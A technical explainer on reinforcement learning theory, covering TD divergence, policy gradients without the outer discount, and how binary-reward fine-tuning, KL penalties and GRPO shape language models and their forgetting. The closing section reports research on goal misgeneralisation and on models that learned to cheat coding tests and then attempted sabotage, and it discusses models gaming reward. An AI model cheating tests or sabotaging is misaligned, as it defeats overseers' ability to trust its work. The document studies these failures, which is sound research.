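The data need not match the policy exactly. In this example, with small steps, w grows only if more than about 73% of the updates come from A. Hanna likewise suggests, as a question, that off-policy learning may be safe when the two policies are close. But less extreme proportions can still cause divergence in other environments. For any fixed sampling distribution over two or more states, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy construct an environment and a linear model for which TD learning diverges if the discount factor is high enough.

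Nonlinear models can diverge even with on-policy data. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy give an example with three states and no rewards, in which the values the model can represent lie on an outward spiral. Each target is closer to zero than the current values but rotated, and moving along the spiral towards it takes the values further from zero. They describe the model as somewhat contrived and leave open whether neural networks can behave this way.

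### Deep value learning without a target network

Deep Q-learning combines all three ingredients. It estimates the value of each action in each state. It computes its targets as if the agent will choose the best next action, although the data come from a more exploratory policy. Its best-known version, the deep Q-network (DQN), also trains on old experience from a store called a replay buffer.

DQN stabilises training with a target network, a lagged copy of the main network that supplies the next-state values. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two ways to update the target network. A hard update copies the main network's weights at fixed intervals, while a soft update moves the target network's weights slightly towards the main network's at every step.

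In the example of A and B, a target network slows the divergence but doesn't stop it. If training copies the weight to the target network every ten steps, w grows by 52% between copies, compared with 116% over ten steps without a target network. If w converges before each copy, each copied value is 1.8 times the previous one.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) argues that target networks make training steadier but do not change where it settles. For linear models, training with target networks converges to the projected fixed point on on-policy data but may fail to converge on off-policy data. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) notes that the usual theory of linear Q-learning does not fully explain why target networks work as well as they do.

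*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) replaces the target network with changes to the model itself. The paper starts from a condition on the Jacobian J of the average update. If vᵀJv is negative for every direction v and almost all weights, the update moves the weights towards a fixed point, and training converges with suitable shrinking step sizes. The Jacobian plays the role that the Hessian plays for a loss, but it need not be symmetric.

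They split vᵀJv into two parts. For a value model, the first is

γE[(v·∇V(s′))(v·∇V(s))] − E[(v·∇V(s))²]

The first part is always negative for on-policy data but can be positive for other data. With a v of length 1 and updates only from A, it is 0.9 × 2 × 1 − 1 = 0.8. The second part multiplies the TD error by the model's second derivatives, so it is zero for linear models and can cause divergence in nonlinear ones.

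Their remedy combines layer normalisation, which limits the size of the internal features, with a penalty on the squared size of the weights. If A and B had equal features, instead of one being twice the other, w would shrink by 1% per step. Equal feature sizes don't guarantee convergence in models with many features, so the convergence proof also uses the penalty. The proof covers off-policy data and nonlinear models, and requires neither a target network nor a replay buffer.

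Gallici and colleagues tested the method on Baird's counterexample, an environment in which off-policy TD learning provably diverges. The regularised model could converge where unregularised versions failed. They also built PQN, a complete algorithm that collects experience from many copies of the environment at once. It was competitive with Rainbow, a more complex descendant of DQN, on Atari games, and trained up to 50 times faster than traditional DQN. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) builds on PQN with a different network design and also uses no target network.

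These results show that deep value learning can be stable without target networks. The learned values may still be inaccurate because, as Gallici and colleagues note, the value error at a TD fixed point need not be zero. A strong penalty can also stabilise training by pulling the weights towards zero, which is harmless in the example only because the true values are zero.

### A policy gradient with a missing discount

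Policy gradient methods adjust the weights θ of the policy π itself. Let J_γ be the expected discounted return from the start of an episode and J₁ the expected undiscounted return. The gradient of the first is

∇J_γ = E[Σₜ γᵗ Q_γ(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

Here Q_γ(s, a) is the expected discounted return after taking action a in state s. The discount appears twice, once inside Q_γ and once as the outer factor γᵗ, which gives less weight to decisions later in the episode. With γ = 0.99, a decision at step 500 has a weight of only 0.0066, so it would have almost no effect on training.

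Many implementations keep the discount inside Q_γ but omit the outer factor. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2020) proved that the resulting update F is not, in general, the gradient of any objective. They revised the paper in October 2026 to correct and clarify the mathematics, but kept the main result and the examples.

Their proof uses an episode of at most two decisions. In the first state, action 1 leads to a second state and action 2 ends the episode. In the second state, action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 2 earns nothing. The policy chooses action 1 with probability σ(θ₁) in the first state and σ(θ₂) in the second, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The update is

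F₁ = γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂),  F₂ = σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)

and its cross derivatives differ by

∂F₂/∂θ₁ − ∂F₁/∂θ₂ = (1 − γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)

This is positive for every θ₁ and θ₂ if γ is below 1, so F has no potential in any region, however small.

The failure is harmless in this case. The undiscounted return is σ(θ₁)σ(θ₂), and F is its gradient with the first component multiplied by γ, so following F never lowers the return. For γ > 0, rescaling θ₁ restores the symmetry, as in the earlier example with two learning rates. To find out whether the missing factor can do damage, we need an example in which following F lowers the return.

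### How the update can reach the worst policy

Nota and Thomas show that F can be written as

F = Σ_s d(s)∇V_γ(s)

where d(s) is the probability of starting in s plus (1 − γ) times the expected number of later visits to s. In *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, Nota (2022) proves that the same weights turn discounted values into the undiscounted return, J₁ = Σ_s d(s)V_γ(s). By the product rule,

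∇J₁ = F + Σ_s V_γ(s)∇d(s)

F thus leaves out part of the gradient of the undiscounted return, the term for how the policy changes which states the agent visits. TD learning similarly leaves out the effect of the weights on its target.

In Nota and Thomas's second example, the missing term is large. The agent makes two choices that affect its rewards, and a single weight sets the same probability p of taking action 1 in both.

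| Reward | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the first choice | 1 | −1 |
| At the second choice | −2 | 2 |
| After the second choice | 100 | −100 |

Always choosing action 1 maximizes both the first reward and the total reward. The discounted return with γ = 0 is 2p − 1 and the undiscounted return is 198p − 99, and both rise with p.

But at γ = 0, the update credits each action only with its immediate reward. The first choice contributes 2p(1 − p) to F and the second contributes −4p(1 − p), which gives

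F = −2p(1 − p)

The true discounted gradient would multiply the second contribution by γ = 0, and the true undiscounted gradient would include the later 100 or −100. Without either correction, exact updates drive p to 0 from every starting point. The discounted return approaches −1 and the undiscounted return approaches −99, which are their lowest possible values. The policy converges, but the weight diverges to minus infinity.

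This differs from ordinary short-sightedness. In another of the paper's examples, the agent can take a reward of 1 now or 2 later, and with γ = ½ the update leads it to take the 1. That choice gives the worst undiscounted return but the best discounted return, so the update does maximise one of the two objectives.

A discount factor of zero is extreme. If the reward of 100 or −100 comes one step after the second choice, any γ above 0.01 reverses the result. But Nota and Thomas note that similar failures are possible in long tasks with γ at 0.99 or higher. Suppose γ = 0.99, the second choice comes 69 steps after the first, and the large reward comes 459 steps after that. Both returns still rise with p, but the update lowers p.

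The example also depends on using one probability for both choices. A policy with a separate weight for each choice would at least learn the right first action. But sharing is common in practice, because neural networks use the same weights in many states and an agent may be unable to tell two states apart. *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives another example with indistinguishable states in which omitting the outer discount leads to a much worse result.

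### What this means for implementations

By the theorem, for every γ below 1 there is some environment and policy for which F is not a gradient, though F can be a gradient in other environments. If each episode has a single step, the outer factor is always 1, so omitting it changes nothing. If γ is 1, F is exactly the gradient of the undiscounted return.

Nota also shows that the gap between F and ∇J₁ is at most a constant times 1 − γ. The gradient of the undiscounted return tends to zero if that return is bounded, the policy is smooth enough, and γ rises towards 1 fast enough as the learning rate shrinks. As with gradient ascent in general, training may still stop short of the best policy. At a fixed γ, the bound on the gap depends on the constant, which can grow with episode length and reward size. A γ of 0.99 may therefore be close enough to 1 for a short task but not for a long one.

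Nota and Thomas reviewed the eight policy gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular software library, to see how common the omission is. All eight omit the outer discount, but only one of the accompanying papers mentions the omission. Two others, on A3C and ACKTR, make incorrect claims about the gradient.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to all eight algorithms, because it concerns exact updates on data from the current policy. Some of them use replay buffers, add a reward for randomness or rescale the gradient. PPO, one of the most widely used, builds a temporary objective from each batch of data and takes several gradient steps on it before replacing it with one built from the next batch. Similarly, each step of TD learning follows the gradient of a squared error whose target is briefly held fixed. Methods without the outer discount often work well, and Nota and Thomas say the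 reason is still an open question.

Language model fine-tuning often avoids the problem because it uses no discount (γ = 1), so there is no outer factor to omit. Methods that give every token in a response the same advantage, as GRPO usually does, do not discount the final reward for earlier tokens. The theorem becomes relevant again if a developer introduces a discount, for instance to train an agent on long tasks with many rewards.

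### What the missing potential leaves open

Whether either update has a potential does not by itself determine where it ends. In the cycle of three states, TD learning has no potential but converges to the correct values. The runaway value and the worst-case policy do have potentials, because each involves only one weight and any continuous update of a single weight has a potential. The runaway value comes from descent on −0.4w², which has no minimum, and the worst-case policy comes from ascent on 1 − 2p, the expected reward without the final 100 or −100. Both failures follow exactly from these functions, but no one would choose either function as an objective.

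An update can also fail when it has no potential. Suppose each episode begins at random either in the environment from Nota and Thomas's proof or in the one that leads to the worst policy, with separate weights for each. The combined update at γ = 0 then has no potential and still drives p to 0. On-policy TD learning with linear features avoids this because its average update always points partly towards a fixed point with bounded error. The policy gradient without its outer discount has no comparable guarantee at a fixed γ below 1.

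## Reinforcement learning of language models: many policies with the same reward

Even when an update follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, the reward may not determine the policy. This is common in fine-tuning language models, where a program often gives each response a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Most problems have many correct responses, which may differ in method or only in wording, and all of them receive the same reward.

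### Three responses

Suppose a model can give three responses to a prompt. Response A is wrong, and B and C are correct. Before training, the model gives A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.1. The expected reward is the total probability of B and C, so every policy that never gives A earns the maximum of 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the same problem arises on a larger scale in language models. A policy that always gives the same correct answer earns as much as one that keeps the original model's variety of correct answers.

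One way to choose among these optima is to ask which differs least from the starting policy. The usual measure is the KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

The sum runs over all responses y. The divergence is zero only if p and q are equal, and it is infinite if p ever gives a response that q never gives. It also depends on the order of p and q. If π₀ is the starting policy and π the trained one, researchers call KL(π‖π₀) the reverse KL and KL(π₀‖π) the forward KL.

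For a policy that gives B with probability b and C otherwise, the reverse KL is

b log(b/0.3) + (1 − b) log((1 − b)/0.1)

The reverse KL divergence from the starting policy is lowest at b = 0.75, where it equals log(1/0.4), or about 0.92. It is 1.20 for always giving B and 2.30 for always giving C. The mixture at b = 0.75 keeps the original 3:1 ratio of B to C, so it is the starting policy with every wrong response filtered out. Dymetman calls it the filtered model and shows that, for any right-or-wrong reward, it is the optimal policy closest to the starting policy in reverse KL.

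### Two gradients with different limits

The natural policy gradient measures a step by how much it changes the policy, not the weights. With one weight per response, it is the multiplicative weights update from self-play, but with fixed rewards. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the general form. Each step multiplies the probabilities of B and C by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 3:1 and the policy converges to (0, 0.75, 0.25). With a step size η of 1, the model is correct about 99% of the time after five steps.

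The ordinary gradient behaves differently. Let each response have one weight θ and a probability proportional to e^θ. The slope of the expected reward in each weight is then the response's probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. (*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the formula for problems with many states.) If s is the total probability of B and C, gradient flow gives

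dθ_B/dt = p_B(1 − s),  dθ_C/dt = p_C(1 − s)

B starts out more likely, so its weight grows faster than C's. Dividing one equation by the other shows that e^(−θ_C) − e^(−θ_B) stays constant. If the weights start at the logarithms of the probabilities, this constant is 1/0.1 − 1/0.3, or about 6.67. Therefore e^(θ_C) never exceeds 0.15, while e^(θ_B) grows without limit, so the policy converges to always giving B.

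| Chance of a correct response | B : C under the natural gradient | B : C under the ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 3 | 8 |
| 99% | 3 | 24 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 74 |

The collapse is slow. The probability of A falls as 1/(2t), the same order as the bound that *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves for problems with a single best action. The probability of C falls more slowly, as about 0.31/√t. When the model is correct 90% of the time, C still has its original probability of 10%, and it takes about 900 units of time to drop below 1%. A short run can therefore appear to preserve diversity.

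As with maximum-margin classifiers, two methods that improve the same objective reach different optima because they measure the size of a step differently. The optimum also depends on the starting probabilities. If B and C begin with equal probabilities, the ordinary gradient keeps them equal. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves a similar result for a linear model with exact gradients, and studies how randomly sampled prompts disturb the symmetry.

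### A penalty that selects one policy

A common way to remove the ambiguity is to subtract a KL penalty from the reward and maximise

E[r] − β KL(π‖π₀)

The optimum is proportional to π₀(y)e^(r(y)/β). With β = 0.5, the probability of each correct response relative to A rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the policy becomes about (0.17, 0.62, 0.21). With one weight per response, this is the only policy with finite weights at which the gradient of the objective is zero. Any update that converges to a critical point at finite weights therefore reaches this policy, so we can predict it from the penalised reward. However, the model still gives the wrong answer 17% of the time, and reducing that to 1% requires β = 0.2.

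The effect of a given β depends on the starting model. Dymetman calculates that a target of 90% correct responses requires β = 0.23 if the model starts at 10%, but β = 0.45 if it starts at 50%. He suggests setting the target and deriving β from it.

As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the filtered model, (0, 0.75, 0.25). When β is exactly zero, the ordinary gradient leads to (0, 1, 0). A tiny penalty and no penalty therefore have different limits, much as Adam's limit changes when ε is exactly zero. Here too, the limit may be a poor guide to a real run, because once C has become rare, the penalty's push on its weight is proportional to both β and C's small probability. Dymetman saw this in a small model that could represent the filtered model exactly. With a small β, exact gradient ascent still collapsed onto very few responses, because the reward dominated early in training.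 Starting from a policy trained with a larger β substantially reduced the collapse.

### RL's Razor

Many developers omit the KL penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model even without the penalty, because it is on-policy: the model trains on responses it has just generated. They claim that, of all the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning favours those closest in KL to the original. This would help explain why it causes less forgetting of old abilities.

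Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, science questions and tool use. One set of runs used GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty. The other used supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of given example answers. Larger models had written those answers for mathematics and science. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between accuracy on the new task and performance on six older benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss on the older benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning weakened older abilities as it improved accuracy on the new task, most sharply in mathematics.

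To find the cause, they built a smaller test called ParityMNIST. The network receives a picture of a handwritten digit and may output any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. They first trained the network on this task and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, then fine-tuned it on parity alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. In one supervised version, they labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. In another, they split the labels for even digits between 0 and 4 and those for odd digits between 1 and 5. Both sets of labels are correct, but training on them moves the network towards different policies.

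A single curve relating forgetting to the forward KL on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), and it held for reinforcement learning and both supervised versions. The R² was 0.93 for the reverse KL, but only 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, the forward KL had a lower R² of 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute partly to noise in their estimates.

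They then created an "oracle" set of parity labels by sampling from the fully correct policy closest to the starting network. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched the reinforcement learning result. Both findings suggest that forgetting depends on the policy that training reaches, not on the algorithm itself.

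### Does reinforcement learning find the closest policy?

The oracle's success also counts against the strongest version of the claim, that reinforcement learning finds the closest fully correct policy. If it had, the oracle labels could have matched that policy but should not have beaten it.

*RL's Razor* includes a theorem that policy gradients converge to the optimal policy with the lowest reverse KL. In the three-response example, however, the ordinary gradient ends at a divergence of 1.20, above the minimum of 0.92. The results differ because the proof treats training as repeatedly filtering the wrong responses out of the current policy and fitting a new policy to the rest. It requires each fit to be exact, or the fitting errors to have a finite sum.

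An exact fit would take the example to (0, 0.75, 0.25) in one round, but a gradient step moves only slightly towards the filtered policy before the next round of filtering. The error left after each step is −log s, which shrinks roughly as 1/(2ηk) after k steps, so the sum of the errors is infinite. The theorem therefore describes filtering and refitting, not the ordinary policy gradient. Shenfeld and colleagues warn that neural networks may violate another of the theorem's assumptions, about the geometry of the set of policies, but the example fails even though its policies satisfy that assumption.

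On-policy training can still end closer to the starting model than supervised training does, because it reinforces responses the model already tends to give, whereas labels from elsewhere can pull the model towards very unlikely ones. A policy that always gives B has a KL divergence of 1.20 from the starting model, compared with 2.30 for a policy trained to match labels that always give C. How close on-policy training stays to the minimum depends on the problem. If 1,000 correct responses shared the starting model's 0.4 probability almost equally, the minimum would still be 0.92, but a policy that collapsed completely onto the most likely of them would have a divergence of about 7.8.

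The direction of the KL also matters. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) notes that the Razor is naturally a statement about reverse KL, but researchers often measure forgetting against forward KL. Forward KL is infinite for any policy that never gives A, so it can only compare policies that still make mistakes. When the example reaches 99% correct, forward KL is 2.09 with a 3:1 ratio and 2.20 with the 24:1 ratio that the ordinary gradient produces, so the loss of C barely changes it. Forward KL can therefore predict forgetting well even if reinforcement learning does not find the closest policy.

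### Replications and rival explanations

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) confirm that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, then tested them on the other tasks. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. Like Shenfeld and colleagues, they attribute the reduced forgetting to on-policy data.

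One of their baselines, supervised training on correct responses generated by the initial model, does not fit the KL account well. With unlimited samples, those responses would follow the filtered model, which is the closest optimum. Yet for a similar gain on the new task, this baseline caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that a finite set of long responses represents the filtered model poorly, and repeated training can fit those particular responses instead of the distribution they came from. A lower learning rate reduced both the forgetting and the gain. Generating new responses at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced forgetting and took less computation than generating them at every step.

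Lai and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, Lai's group attributes this to learning from incorrect responses. Shenfeld's group tested that explanation on the science questions. An on-policy method that ignored incorrect responses behaved like GRPO, while SimPO, which learns from fixed sets of correct and incorrect responses, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The first result is expected mathematically, because subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the exact policy gradient unchanged. Whether incorrect responses get a zero or a negative score therefore affects only the noise in the gradient estimate.

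Other experiments suggest that distance from the starting model does not fully explain forgetting. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared two models that had drifted almost equally far, by 0.01093 and 0.01092. One retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. The experiment was small and measured drift by maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between sets of samples, rather than by KL divergence, so it does not directly contradict the KL result. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studied distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's output probabilities. It found that the learning rate affected forgetting more than the choice of which model generated the training responses. Distillation uses no reward, but the result suggests that comparisons between training methods need a well-tuned learning rate for each method.

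*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* suggests why training a model to prefer one correct answer over another can damage its other abilities. Supervised examples teach a task's preferred style along with its meaning. In the linear model, fitting the style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers and disrupt earlier predictions, even if every example is correct. Exact policy gradients from a symmetric start avoid this because they do not favor any one of several equally correct answers.

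### What GRPO optimises

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, it does not simply follow the gradient of the expected reward. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out what it follows instead. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. For very large groups, a response with reward r has the advantage

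(r − p)/√(p(1 − p))

Subtracting p does not change the average update, which is therefore ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. GRPO thus has a potential, but it is the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts rather than the average reward.

Davis and Recht show that other methods with right-or-wrong rewards also raise an increasing function of p. REINFORCE raises p itself. Rejection sampling, which generates responses until it has a fixed number of correct ones and trains on those, raises log p. These functions weight prompts differently:

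| Method | Function of p | Weight on a prompt with p = 1%, relative to p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 2 arcsin √p | 5 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 50 |

With large groups, GRPO gives prompts that the model answers correctly 1% or 99% of the time about 5 times the weight of prompts it answers correctly half the time. With eight responses per group, Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups gives a factor of only about 1.4, because many groups contain only wrong or only correct answers and produce no update.

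If the model can learn to answer every prompt perfectly, all these functions have the same maxima, so the choice affects only the course of training. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of them to p itself. With a single prompt, gradient flow follows the same path for each function, but at a different speed. In the three-response example, GRPO's average update therefore also leads the model to always give B, with the same 24:1 ratio at 99% correct. None of these methods can make progress on a problem that the model never answers correctly.

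Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect when there is a KL penalty. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied an idealised GRPO that computes the advantages from the previous policy, finds the best policy for those advantages and repeats. It omits the clipping that normally limits each update. The probability of success then follows

pₙ = 1/(1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) exp(−1/(β√(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁) + ε))))

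where p₀ is the starting value and ε a small constant. Mroueh proves that the fixed points of this recursion lie above p₀.

In the three-response example with β = 0.5 and a very small ε, the probability of success rises from 40% to 97.5% in the first round and to above 99.99% in the second. With the same penalty and the ordinary reward, it stops at 83%. As the model improves, the rewards vary less, so GRPO magnifies the remaining differences and the penalty has less effect. The ratio of B to C stays at 3:1 throughout, because this idealised version solves each round exactly instead of taking gradient steps.

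### Loss of diversity

The collapse is worse when gradients are estimated from samples than when they are computed exactly. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) trained a small model with GRPO on a task with three correct tokens. The total probability of a correct answer stayed high, but the most likely token's lead over the others grew steadily, and runs that started with more unequal probabilities collapsed faster. Once a correct token became too rare to appear in the samples, it received almost no further reinforcement and could not recover.

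Researchers usually look for lost diversity by comparing Pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, with Pass@k, the chance of solving it at least once in k attempts. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), Nguyen, La and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose throughout training, but after about 300 steps Pass@256 fell below that of the base model and kept falling. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) describes this pattern as a common result of training with right-or-wrong rewards.

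When training collapses the model onto one of several correct answers to a problem, that collapse cannot by itself lower Pass@k. In the three-response example, the total probability of B and C always rises, so Pass@k rises. Pass@k falls only if the model becomes less likely to solve some problems. Suppose it solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0.1%. Average Pass@1 rises from 26% to 45%, but average Pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%.

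Nguyen and colleagues found evidence for this kind of interference. Updates on some problems increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions to others, and this effect correlated strongly with the fall in Pass@k. They argue that most of the correct samples often come from problems the base model already solves, so the strategies that work on those problems spread to others where those strategies fail. Loss of diversity can therefore hurt accuracy when different problems need different strategies, even if it does no harm on any single problem considered alone.

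Dymetman shows that the limits of a model can also cause collapse. In his example, a response consists of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and is correct if the first and last tokens match. The trained model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it cannot in general match the last token to the first, but it can learn to repeat one token. With β = 0.2, it gave 000, 111 or 222 in 97% of its responses, and with β = 0.1, it gave 000 alone in 97%. The filtered model gives the other six correct sequences 49% of the time.

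Minimising the forward KL from the filtered model to the trained one gave a far more varied policy within the same class, but only 39% of its responses were correct. The collapse was therefore partly necessary for accuracy, because the model could not be both accurate and varied.

Several of these papers recommend forward KL to preserve diversity, and the three-response example shows how it can help. With a forward KL penalty, the push on C's weight is β(0.1 − p_C), which stays close to 0.1β even when C has almost disappeared. The push from a reverse KL penalty shrinks toward zero as C disappears. Nguyen and colleagues used forward KL and trained only on problems the model rarely solved, and Pass@k improved throughout training. Because they changed both the penalty and the data, this result alone doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

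### Equal reward, different goals

Policies can also respond identically to every training prompt but differently to other prompts. Such policies have the same training reward and the same KL divergence on the training prompts, so these measures can't be used to distinguish them. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

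The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so going right and going to the coin earned the same reward. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the agent more likely to pursue it.

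A simple calculation suggests why rare exceptions may be slow to change the outcome. Suppose an agent chooses between two fixed strategies, starting with "go right" 99% of the time and "go to the coin" 1% of the time. If both always earn a reward of 1, the natural policy gradient never changes the ratio of their probabilities. If "go right" fails in 1% of levels, the ratio changes by a factor of only e^0.01 per step at η = 1, so the two strategies become equally likely only after about 460 steps. A real network does not choose between two fixed strategies, but it too may adopt whichever successful behaviour is easiest to reach from its starting point.

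The way a task is framed can make a similar difference in language models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models on coding tasks where they could cheat on the tests. Models that learned to cheat also behaved worse in unrelated situations, for example by attempting sabotage. When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but the bad behaviour elsewhere largely disappeared. Cheating earned the reward in both cases, so the reward alone does not explain the difference.

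Ordinary fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the reward never measures. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on new tasks and found that their safety and helpfulness scores fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew. Larger models lost less, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that the trade-off between new and old abilities was the same in supervised models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. A model that becomes less safe may have forgotten behaviour it learned earlier rather than acquired a new goal.

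*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that a policy trained on reward need not want reward. In policy gradient methods, the reward sets the size and direction of an update. The update strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded action, and that computation need not represent the reward. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned a way of moving that had earned reward during training.

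One reply is that some systems aim at reward by design, such as a program that predicts the reward of each possible action and picks the highest. Another is that training could produce this aim without anyone building it in. Cotra argued in 2022 that a sufficiently capable model might come to understand its training process and act to earn reward, because this would score higher than the intended behaviour wherever the reward contained mistakes.

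Turner's argument doesn't rule this out, because it is about what training on reward guarantees. Cotra's argument depends on whether the training data contains enough mistakes to give such a policy an advantage, and whether training can reach that policy from its starting point. If the reward is never mistaken, a policy that aims at reward and one that aims at the intended task earn the same reward. Telling them apart then requires a test where the two aims lead to different actions, such as moving the coin in CoinRun.
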